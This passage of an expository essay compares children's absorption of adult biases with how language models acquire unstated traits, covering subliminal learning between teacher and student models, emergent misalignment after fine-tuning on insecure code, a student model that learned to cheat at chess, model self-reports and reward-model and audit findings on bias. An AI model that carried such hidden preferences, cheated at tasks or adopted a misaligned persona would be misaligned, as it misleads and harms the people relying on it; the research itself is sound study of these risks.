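Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start with the same weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Suppose a small training step gives the teacher slightly more of some trait. If the student then takes a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step either moves the student towards the trait or leaves the trait unchanged.

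An invented model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its tendency to write certain numbers is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. The teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a to 1, which also raises its number tendency to 1. The student then trains only to match that number tendency. Because a and b contribute equally to it, training raises both equally until each reaches 0.5. The student's preference for owls has gone from 0 to 0.5 without any training on owls.

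A different model might have the same number tendency, a + b, but a liking for owls of a − b. The same training on the same numbers would leave its liking for owls at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The general argument is short if one measures the mismatch between outputs by squared error. Call the teacher's change in weights Δ, and let J describe how much each output on the training inputs responds to each weight. The outputs of teacher and student then differ by about JΔ. A training step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, and

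Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points against the teacher's. An ordinary training step moves the weights in the direction that improves the trained behaviour fastest. If Δ was a step of this kind towards a preference for owls, a small enough step by the student can't reduce the student's own preference for them. This isn't guaranteed if the teacher's weights moved in some other direction, even one that increased the teacher's preference for owls.

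The theorem concerns the direction of one small step, and the movement may be tiny. It also doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher and student had identical weights and only the instruction differed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help explain that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction works much like adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity, and that this vector carries the trait to the student.

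Other evidence also suggests that the signal depends on the details of a particular model. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student strengthened the transfer, by a factor of 1.9 in one family of models and 1.3 in another. Noise shouldn't strengthen the transfer if the student is learning from some meaning in the numbers.

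### Whether the effect depends on a shortcut in fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, which is expensive. Many researchers use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each original matrix of weights W₀ alone and learns a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. α sets the size of the correction. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and it limits how many independent directions the correction can have. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000 numbers, compared with 16 million in full fine-tuning.

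*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that subliminal learning in models with public weights rose and then fell as the LoRA rank increased. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

The learned preference also depended on the standing instruction, even when this didn't mention animals. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned some student models on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with an opening line identifying the student as ChatGPT. At rank 8, these students named wolves in 97.9 percent of their answers when the test began with the same line, but in 0.9 percent when it began with a line identifying them as Qwen. Meltzoff's babies, by comparison, still copied an action a month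 after seeing it and in a different room.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) soon overturned the claim about LoRA. Nief's team had compared all ranks at one learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights, but low ranks need a higher rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer declined steadily as rank increased, instead of rising and then falling. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a student at rank 1 named the cat 87 percent of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 percent of the time. But with 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly too.

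Repeating examples transferred the preference less effectively than adding new ones. Students at higher ranks that saw the same 10,000 examples 40 times still had a weaker preference than students that saw 25,800 different ones twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model with many adjustable weights can memorise a small dataset, but each new example makes memorising harder, while a preference for cats helps the model fit all the examples at once. They chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer, which slightly inflates the results, but hardly enough to matter for differences this large.

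Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, provide a separate demonstration without LoRA. They trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored cats, then used the students as the part of an image generator that reads the prompt. Given the prompt "My favorite animal.", the generator drew cats more often than with the original model, by 21.4 percentage points with fully fine-tuned students and 9.9 with LoRA students. Only two students were fully fine-tuned, so the comparison between the methods is rough, but the increase itself is clearly above zero.

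Subliminal learning is therefore real, and LoRA isn't necessary for it. But the same data can have a large effect or almost none, depending on settings that have nothing to do with the trait. Feng's results don't contradict Nief's finding about matching instructions, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default instruction they had used in training. Cloud's most consistent results come from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Those results show that the effect occurs in widely used models, but not which training method it requires.

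### From liking owls to treating people differently

Having a favourite animal is very different from having a social bias, which concerns how someone treats people. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits.

| What the teacher did | What the student trained on | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters in a phrase | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
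| Answered in French if the request contained a female name | Number sequences | French in 23.5% of such cases | 0.0% with a male name or no name |
| Cheated at computer chess | Number sequences | Cheated in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The French experiment is the closest in form to bias, since the student treated requests differently according to the sex that a name suggested. It also answered in French for 20.2 percent of requests with female names that had not appeared in the teacher's training. Answering in French is harmless, but a rule with the same structure could make a model curt with women. The transfer was only partial, and it relied on training the student on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next words or symbols, which contain more information than the numbers the teacher wrote.

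To acquire a bias, an observer also has to learn whether the actor likes or dislikes the target. Most experiments on subliminal learning use teachers that love something, so they don't show whether the student acquires the love or only a tendency to mention the thing. Amjith and colleagues therefore trained some students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. When asked what animal they loved, these students named the cat in 39 percent of their answers, compared with 42 percent for students of cat-loving teachers and 8 percent for the original model.

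The direction of the preference did carry over for some other traits. Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite 65 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students of a teacher that hated it. Students of cat-hating teachers also kept some trace of the hatred. When Amjith and colleagues examined which English words best matched the changes in the weights, "disgusting" came first for all 19 students of hating teachers that they analysed. The students had picked up the information, but it didn't reliably determine their answers. A preschooler who made the same mistake after watching Skinner's film would have noticed that the scowls were connected to the woman in black but come away liking her. Amjith and colleagues didn't test social biases, which they leave to future work.

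Subliminally acquired preferences also spread to similar things. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports strong transfer within clusters of similar colours, and Nief's student models whose teacher preferred wolves often named the wolverine. The spread follows similarities the model had already learned, much as a child can extend a dislike only to people she sees as alike. Transfer also varies for reasons nobody has explained. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), teacher models passed on animal preferences through eight new kinds of task, but when the task was summarising, a preference for whales transferred almost completely while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

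### Why a scowl is different

Subliminal learning resembles a child's absorbing an attitude from an adult's face, in that the learner acquires a preference nobody stated. But a scowl means something to anyone who sees it, so even a visitor from another country could watch Skinner's film and tell which woman the actors disliked. The numbers produced by an owl-loving teacher model seem to mean nothing to people or to unrelated models, and they affect the student because of how its own weights happen to link numbers with owls.

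A child and her mother share genes and a basic brain design, but they don't share weights, and a shared design is not enough for subliminal learning. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 are both language models, yet the preference didn't pass between them. The theorem assumes the same starting values for the individual connections, and experience has shaped those differently in the child and the adult long before the child sees the adult scowl at someone.

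"Subliminal" is also the wrong word for the preschool experiments. Psychologists use it for signals too faint or brief to notice, but nearly all of Skinner's preschoolers could say whom the actor preferred.

Experiments in which attitudes do pass between unrelated models are a closer match. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, teacher models with a favourable view of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, Stalin or Ronald Reagan wrote ordinary-looking text, and student models from other families picked up the favourable view from it. Feng and colleagues describe later work on this kind of data, which found that even after filtering, the text contained subtle traces of the preference that human readers and language models could often identify.

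If that explanation is right, unrelated learners need a signal whose meaning they can read. A slightly warm tone in a text is more like a nonverbal signal than a list of numbers is, and a favourable view of Catholicism is at least close to a bias about a group. The student model still learns from a great many examples, whereas the preschoolers watched a half-minute film twice.

### Narrow training that changes broad conduct

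In other experiments, the training examples are readable, but what the models learn spreads surprisingly far beyond them. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes arguing that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), it appeared in roughly 20 percent of responses from GPT-4o and about 50 percent from the newer GPT-4.1.

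Insecure code alone doesn't produce broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a comparison in which Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical code as material for a computer security course, so that its author appeared to be helping a teacher rather than sabotaging a user. Fine-tuning on these examples mostly didn't produce the effect.

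This resembles the dumbbell experiment, in which 18-month-olds did what an adult was trying to do instead of copying her movements. But the model may not have inferred anyone's intention. Because the request mentions the course, the model may simply have learned to write insecure code when a request mentions a course, which would explain why its behaviour didn't change elsewhere.

The same paper identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity, present before any fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of harmful training all drew on. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Strengthening them in a model with no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. This fits the idea that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including villains, and that later training, such as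 fine-tuning on the insecure code, selects among them.

Children in the Redvale experiment also generalised from very little, but they extended an opinion of one person to other members of her group, whereas the model extends one of its own habits to the rest of its conduct. A closer analogue among children would be a girl who became nasty in general after practising one nasty trick. Brey and Shutts's halo effect is also fairly close, because one piece of evidence affected judgements that had little to do with it.

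The learner's role also differs. Skinner's preschoolers watched someone else scowl. Fine-tuning changes what the model itself is likely to produce, so it is more like making a child practise the scowl. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as instructions and responses did. A model can apparently learn to continue an unpleasant document without becoming unpleasant as an assistant.

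Feng and colleagues cite work in which a penalty for drifting from the original model kept the effects of harmful training narrow. In their own experiments, however, similar restraints strengthened subliminal learning. A developer who adopts such a penalty to prevent emergent misalignment could therefore make a model more likely to pick up a teacher's hidden preferences.

### Models that describe their own traits

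If fine-tuning gives a model an unstated trait, the easiest way to discover it would be to ask the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. When the researchers later asked the models to describe how they chose between two lotteries, the models used terms such as "risk-seeking".

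In a follow-up, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. When choosing between flats, for example, one model might give a lot of weight to light and little to rent. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing their own past choices. Random weights make this a good test because a model can't infer them from what people usually want.

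In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that causes emergent misalignment and then on data that reverses it. The misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and these ratings fell after the second round of fine-tuning.

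These reports could be accurate without any self-examination. If training pushes a model towards everything connected with risk, it will pick the riskier lottery and also be more likely to produce the word "risk-seeking". A model that has taken on a villain's character will describe itself as harmful because villains in stories often do. In another follow-up, Wang and colleagues limited a model to learning risky behaviour through a single steering vector, and it could still report the tendency. A vector that makes both risky choices and talk of risk more likely would produce the same result, though *Emergent Introspective Awareness* treats the result as a sign of introspection. Plunkett's results with random weights are harder to explain this way.

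Ordinary self-reports are much less informative. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured models' behaviour in nine tests, such as whether they gave in when a user pushed back, and asked the models to predict their own behaviour. The predictions were almost unrelated to what the models did (r = .04). Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to .24. But asking it to predict the behaviour of capable AI agents in general worked just as well (.28), and other models' descriptions of themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own did.

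These findings needn't conflict. Betley and Vaugrante gave their models strong, unusual traits and asked about those traits. Blandfort and Pawar studied behaviour that models acquired in ordinary training, which a general idea of how AI assistants behave predicts about as well as a model's account of itself. Most of the biases that developers would want to discover are presumably of this second, less dramatic kind. Teaching models to predict their own behaviour better is not straightforward either. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned some narrow predictions, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

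The adults in Schultner's experiments failed to trace their preference back to the actor. Asking a model whether it is risk-seeking doesn't test the equivalent ability, which is knowing where its taste for risk came from. A student model that likes owls might well explain that owls are wise and beautiful, because people who like owls write such things, but this would be a false account of how it came to like them. The error would resemble misattribution, but the adults were mistaken about behaviour they had watched, whereas the student never had any evidence about owls to misremember.

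### Learning more from reliable sources

Observers copied an actor's bias more closely when they thought the actor was competent, and people in Najar's experiments learned little from a player who was usually wrong. In 2023, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language models. They replaced the names of well-known people with meaningless strings and fine-tuned models on statements about which string stood for whom. Each statement began with one of two arbitrary tags, and only statements with one of the tags agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data.

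The researchers then fine-tuned the models on new statements with the same tags, this time without questions and answers that could confirm them. The models absorbed more from statements with the tag that had previously proved reliable, although nobody had told them what either tag meant. In terms of the update rule from the adult experiments, the models behaved as if they had learned a separate κ for each source.

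The model ends up like a child who has learned which adults to believe, and the computation may be partly similar too, since both learn more from sources that have been accurate before. But a child can also judge a source by other things, as most six-year-olds did when they sided with their own team in the music-box experiment. In Krasheninnikov's experiment, the model could distinguish reliable tags from unreliable ones only by their past accuracy.

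Facts also differ from attitudes because they can be checked. Other training data can contradict a statement about a name, and a child can find out that a button doesn't work. There is no comparable check on whether the woman in the black shirt deserved a scowl. An adult who has been right about toys and words may therefore gain influence over whom a child likes, even though her accuracy is no guide to who deserves to be liked. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested only facts, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model would also absorb more attitudes from an accurate source.

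## What text, human ratings and audits reveal about values in language models

The experiments with the owl-loving teacher and the insecure code were artificial, in that researchers chose a trait, put it into the training data and then looked for it. Commercial language models get most of their values from text that people wrote for other reasons and from ratings by people who only had to pick the better answer. Researchers study what values these sources contain by measuring associations between words, patterns in the ratings, or the behaviour of finished models.

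### How text can carry a stereotype that no sentence states

A stereotype is an association between a group and an attribute, such as women and housework, and it can lead to a social bias. *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* (Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples of what a parent might say to a child: "get mommy from the kitchen" and "daddy is still at the office". Both sentences may be true, and neither is a claim about where women belong. But a learner who encounters thousands of such sentences will find "mommy" near household words more often than "daddy". This is the same kind of tally as in the shirts and scowls example.

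Word embeddings turn such tallies into vectors. An algorithm gives each word a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, and adjusts the vectors until words that occur in similar surroundings point in similar directions. One algorithm learns by predicting missing words. Given "the brown ___ wagged its tail", it may predict "bag" at first and "dog" later. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the words are, with 1 meaning the same direction. Two words can have similar vectors even if they rarely appear in the same sentence, as long as they appear near similar words.

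Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, used these cosines to build a counterpart to the Implicit Association Test. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A and B, they calculate

s(w) = average cosine of w with A − average cosine of w with B.

They then compare two groups of words, X and Y:

effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across all the words.

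Here is an invented example with two words for women and two for men.

| Word | Similarity to home words | Similarity to work words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| mommy | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| he | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| daddy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The average score is 0.15 for the words for women and 0.05 for the words for men. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.071, so the effect size is 0.10/0.071 ≈ 1.4, which is large given that the maximum is 2. The test is relative, like the Implicit Association Test, so the effect can be large even though "daddy" is closer to home than to work. A large effect size means that the two groups of words separate cleanly, but the gap between them can be tiny. If every score in the last column were a hundred times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.4.

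Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to vectors already trained on 840 billion words of web text. The table compares the results with those of people who took the Implicit Association Test.

| Association | People | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
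| Women with family, men with careers | 0.72 | 1.81 |

The effects go in the same direction every time, but their sizes are not comparable, because one column describes variation among people and the other describes variation among words in text written by millions of people. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the work in *Science* in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They sensibly weakened the claim by dropping the word "necessarily" from the earlier title.

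The 2016 draft proposes that before psychologists build an elaborate theory of how a child acquires a prejudice, they should test the null hypothesis that learning language is enough to explain it. The draft doesn't predict that it usually will be enough. The result shows that the information is present in text for a learner to find, but the algorithm read far more words than anyone hears in a lifetime, and children may not learn from words the way it does.

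The test also doesn't show that the stereotypes were unstated. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the score mixes explicit and implicit bias. A web page declaring that women belong at home shifts the vectors in the same direction as a remark about mommy and the kitchen, and the score doesn't show which of them caused the shift.

Some of the associations are also accurate. In the 2016 draft, the strength of an occupation name's association with women correlated at .90 with the percentage of women in that occupation, across 50 occupations. An algorithm that learns that most nurses are women has learned a fact, which becomes a stereotype when someone uses it to guess what job a particular woman has or to judge what job she ought to have.

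### Gender stereotypes in what children hear

Charlesworth and colleagues used seven smaller collections of text that are closer to a child's experience, with more than 65 million words in total. They included transcripts of 6,518 conversations between caregivers and children, who were about three years old on average. The researchers tested whether words for women were closer than words for men to "good", home, art and reading, and whether words for men were closer to "bad", work, science and maths.

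| Source | Average of the four associations | Women with home, men with work |
|---|---|---|
| Children's speech to parents | 0.61 | 0.69 (p = .08) |
| Parents' speech to children | 0.44 | −0.13 (p = .80) |
| Children's books | 0.76 | 1.05 (p = .02) |
| Children's films and television | 0.27 | 0.97 (p = .008) |
| Adults' telephone conversations | 1.02 | 1.07 (p = .01) |
| Adults' books | 0.67 | 1.09 (p = .01) |
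| Adults' films and television | 0.32 | 0.69 (p = .10) |

Across all seven sources, each of the four associations was reliably present, and the combined effect was 0.57. The individual results were much less certain. Only 8 of the 28 had a p-value clearly below .05, and the averages for the two film and television collections were not significant. The children's books date from 1820 to 1922, so they represent older literature better than what parents now read to their children. But *What Might Books Be Teaching Young Children About Gender?* examined 247 popular contemporary books and found similar patterns, with words for emotions associated with femininity and words for tools with masculinity.

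The oddest result in the table is that parents' speech to children showed no association between women and home (−0.13), the stereotype that the kitchen and office examples illustrate. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that mothers talking at home often say things like "mommy needs to work" and "daddy comes home soon", which would cancel out the pattern.

The children in the same conversations scored 0.69. If that difference is real, they were not getting the association from their parents' words. An obvious alternative source is watching who cooks and who leaves for work in the morning. But each figure has a standard error of about 0.4, so the gap of 0.82 is only about one and a half times its standard error. A much larger collection of family speech could show whether the difference is real.

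It is also hard to tell whether the children learned about occupations from words or from watching. In the children's speech, the association between an occupation and men correlated at .46 with the share of men in that job in 1998. A child could have learned such an association from hearing about nurses or from meeting some.

These findings matter for the argument that children catch biases from adults' faces and posture. Ruling out open teaching doesn't leave nonverbal signals as the only explanation, because word patterns can also convey an unstated attitude, and parents have even less reason to notice those patterns than to notice a scowl. But the evidence from children's language concerns gender, and one of its four associations favours women. We can't assume it applies to race, which many White American parents avoid mentioning to their children. Like the study of preschool educators'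 gaze, it also identifies a signal children could learn from without showing that they do.

### What a transcript leaves out

Some of the transcripts included notes on the speaker's tone of voice. Charlesworth and colleagues deleted these notes and the punctuation before training their word vectors. That was reasonable for a study of words, but the parents' score of −0.13 therefore doesn't measure their manner of speaking. It would not capture, for example, a mother who talked about fathers and offices in balanced sentences but sighed whenever she mentioned one of them.

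Film and television scripts lose even more, because a list of spoken lines would not preserve the differences in warmth that Weisbuch and colleagues found in silent clips. Charlesworth and colleagues attribute the low scores of their film and television transcripts mainly to how recent the transcripts are. The scores may also be low because scriptwriters leave more of the characterisation to the actors, and word counts can't measure what actors convey without words.

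A language model encounters nonverbal signals in its training text only where a writer describes them, as when a character in a novel stiffens, smirks or looks away. The writer has usually interpreted the signal already. Someone who reads "She eyed him with contempt" learns what the look meant, whereas Skinner's preschoolers had to work that out from a face. Writers also choose expressions that matter to the story, so the small, habitual coolness that Meltzoff and Gilliam have in mind mostly goes unrecorded.

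A model trained on video and sound could receive social cues that nobody has put into words. The most useful experiment would be to train two models on the same family recordings, one on the transcripts alone and the other on the faces and voices as well, and then test both for biases that the transcripts don't express. If only the second model acquired them, the recordings must contain a nonverbal signal that a model can learn. The preschool films can't establish this because the researchers put the signal there themselves.

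### From choices to scores

After pretraining, developers typically train the model on human ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of different language models' answers. When someone asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer.

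They had good reason to choose the second answer, since it was right. But it was also longer, more polite and more cautious, and the recorded choice doesn't show which of these qualities decided it. A reward model has to infer this from many such comparisons. The formula for its predictions, σ(r(A) − r(B)), uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training a reward model is therefore logistic regression on score differences, and that the result is a proxy, not an absolute measure.

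Suppose that raters compare pairs of answers that are equally good, except that one answer in each pair uses bullet points. They pick the bullet points 63 percent of the time. The scores that fit these choices best satisfy σ(gap) = 0.63, so

gap = ln(0.63/0.37) ≈ 0.53.

The reward model now scores bullet points about 0.53 higher. The score alone gives no way to distinguish this gap from one that raters created by preferring true answers to false ones.

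Training the language model on these scores can then enlarge the preference. Let β be the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. If that model used bullet points half the time, and training reaches the best trade-off between score and penalty, the new share is

σ(0.53/β).

| β | Share of answers with bullet points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% |

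When the penalty strength β is 1, the model uses bullet points exactly as often as the raters chose them. If the penalty is weaker, the model nearly always does what the raters only mildly preferred. In Schultner's experiments, by contrast, bias lost more than half its strength between actor and observer.

### A rater's taste and an actor's bias

Observers in Schultner's sharing game saw an actor keep choosing blue players and came to believe that blue players shared more. A reward model does something similar when it turns the raters' fondness for bullet points into a higher score for the answer, and here the resemblance goes some way into the computation. Write d for the gap between the two scores and C for the rater's choice, 1 for bullet points and 0 otherwise. Each training step changes the gap by roughly

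new d = d + η[C − σ(d)],

where η is the size of the step. The observer's rule contained a term of the same form, κ(A − Q), which is the value-shaping part. In both cases, the learner compares a choice with what it expected and moves its estimate towards the choice.

However, the observer's rule had a second term, α(R − Q), for whether the player shared, which kept pulling the values of blue and green back together. With the numbers from the sharing game, where actors picked blue 63 percent of the time, this term held the gap between the groups to about 0.09. Setting α to zero nearly triples the gap, to 0.26. A reward model trained only on comparisons is like an observer who sees the actor's choices but not what the players do. It has no equivalent of the second term, because whether an answer is true affects the score only if it affects what raters choose.

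This also affects whether "misattribution" is the right word. Schultner's observers were wrong about something they had seen. The reward model's score is a fairly good estimate of what raters will choose, and the model has no separate estimate of quality that could be wrong in the same way. A developer who reads the score as a measure of how good the answer is makes a mistake that resembles the observers'.

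### Preferences that raters did not state

The 63 percent was invented, but real raters do reward things nobody asked them to consider. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the PRISM ratings. In PRISM, 1,396 people said how important seven qualities were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same question, so differences between questions or between raters could not explain the results.

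Of the features measured, answer length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had never mentioned it. Answers one standard deviation longer than average scored 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the question was associated with a 3.69-point increase, lists and headings with a 1.93-point increase, and refusal phrases with a 2.14-point decrease. Cautionary phrases had almost no association with ratings (0.05 points), even though people had rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100.

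Raters who said that a quality mattered to them did tend to prefer answers from models that other people perceived as strong on that quality. The link disappeared only when Chen and colleagues replaced people's perceptions with a measurement of the text. For example, they measured how informative an answer was by counting its figures and capitalised words, and this count was almost unrelated to how factual people found the answer (0.01 standard deviations). Longer answers did strike people as more factual (0.09).

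People therefore seem to know which qualities they want in a text but not which features make it seem to have them. Skinner and Perry's viewers similarly liked a man for his behaviour and overlooked how others had treated him. The parallel isn't exact, because longer answers often do contain more information, and counting capital letters is a crude way to measure facts. Raters also showed some insight into length, since those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones.

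Chen and colleagues chose in advance which features to measure. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let an algorithm look for them. It converts the two answers in each pair into vectors, subtracts one from the other, and learns to describe the difference using only about 4 of 32 possible features at a time. A language model then puts each feature into words. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant. A few of the results:

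| Source of the ratings | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing models | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF, a dataset on helpfulness and harm | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
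| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

HH-RLHF's raters wanted a model to deflect unethical requests, while LMArena's users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains a model on contradictory preferences. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, a model's safety score improved by 37 percent with no loss in general performance. Being able to correct the data is a practical advantage over the childhood case, since nobody can change the scowls a child has already seen.

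The penalty for sustainability is the largest in the table and the closest to a value. It may mean that these raters care little about the environment, or that people who asked for holiday tips disliked getting a lecture on carbon. The example of the player who keeps her onion raises the same problem. Movva and colleagues also stress that a model can learn a feature that didn't cause the raters' choices. If answers about sustainability happened to be worse written, a model could learn to avoid the topic even if raters objected only to the writing.

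These features concern answers, not people, so none of them is a social bias, but some could turn into one. PRISM's raters preferred neutral, formal language and disliked informality, and ways of speaking differ between regions, classes and ethnic groups. A reward model that gives slang lower scores might therefore also give lower scores to text that resembles a particular group's speech, even if no rater disliked anybody in that group. A straightforward test would be to write the same answers in several dialects and compare their scores.

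### Fair answers and slanted word lists

Audits examine what the finished model does rather than what it was trained on. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) began with GPT-4, which did very well on existing tests of bias. When a question gave too little information to decide, for instance, which of two people had been lazy, GPT-4 correctly answered 98 percent of the time that it couldn't tell.

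Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a different task. The prompt lists some words and asks the model to write one of two group labels after each. With labels a and b, and words that stereotypes link to each group, the score is

bias = (share of a's words that fit the stereotype of a) + (share of b's words that fit the stereotype of b) − 1.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and an even split gives 0. In one of GPT-4's answers about school subjects, "girl" followed five arts subjects and two sciences, while "boy" followed five sciences and two arts subjects. That answer scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43. In an answer about race, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

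A single list about school subjects is weak evidence of bias. Assigning seven "girl" labels and seven "boy" labels at random would produce a list at least this stereotyped about one time in seven. Random assignment would produce the list about race only about once in 13,000 tries. Across more than 33,000 prompts, the eight models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to show more bias.

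The words "black" and "white" produced the strongest racial results, and African names produced a smaller effect. English speakers also describe moods, days and markets as "black", so part of the extreme score may reflect those uses. A model could also treat the word as a colour when it appears in a list without context, and not draw on what it had learned about racism.

The second task tested decisions by having the model make up profiles of two people and then assign them to two roles. For example, it might decide whether Julia or Ben, a married couple, should lead a workshop on weddings, with the other leading one on management. The assignments were again biased towards stereotypes, though less strongly than in the first task. GPT-4 tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a White one for an executive job.

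Each extra unit of bias on the word lists was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. Bai and colleagues see this as evidence that the word lists can help predict discrimination. The link is weaker than it looks, though, because GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, one after the other, and the tasks matched in content. A model that has just written "Julia" next to "wedding" may assign her the wedding workshop because that fits the text it has already written.

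In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested language models with a subtler cue, dialect. They gave the models statements in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the speakers. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death in hypothetical criminal cases. Yet when asked directly about Black people, the models described them much more favourably. Dialect, like tone of voice, conveys information that the words don't state. But dialect conveys who the target is, whereas the nonverbal signals in the preschool films conveyed what an actor thought of the target.

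### How far the gap resembles the human one

People who sincerely endorse equality often show bias on the Implicit Association Test, and Bai and colleagues liken them to models that pass direct tests of bias but fail indirect ones. They also warn against comparing the scores. The human test measures reaction times, which people find hard to control, whereas a model writes out its associations in full with no time pressure. The word-list task is indirect only because researchers ask the model about words like "agony" and "joyful" instead of asking what it thinks of Black people.

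Part of the gap may come from the format of the questions. The direct tests let GPT-4 answer that it couldn't tell, while the word lists and workshops made it choose. GPT-4 showed less bias when Bai and colleagues asked it yes-or-no questions about one person at a time instead of asking it to compare people. For example, it nearly always agreed that female students should study science. Forced choices also seemed to bring out more bias in children and in Schultner's participants. An audit that gave models forced choices on openly racial questions and free choices on the word lists would show how much of the gap comes from the format.

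The remaining gap could still have different causes in people and models. A person may hide an opinion, or fail to notice an association she would reject. In a model, the gap could arise more simply, because raters and developers penalise the blatant statements they think to look for, and this training may not affect unusual tasks such as labelling a list of adjectives. Bai and colleagues liken the training to the way societies teach people egalitarian principles while older associations survive. The comparison has some merit, since a child whose parents scold her for racist remarks may stop making them but keep the dislike, and a model whose training penalises racist sentences may similarly stop producing them but keep the word associations. But the similarity is in how the gap could arise, and it doesn't require the model to have a hidden or unconscious opinion.

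Bai and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, and it mostly failed to find any. Similarly, Schultner's observers overlooked the actor's influence on them.

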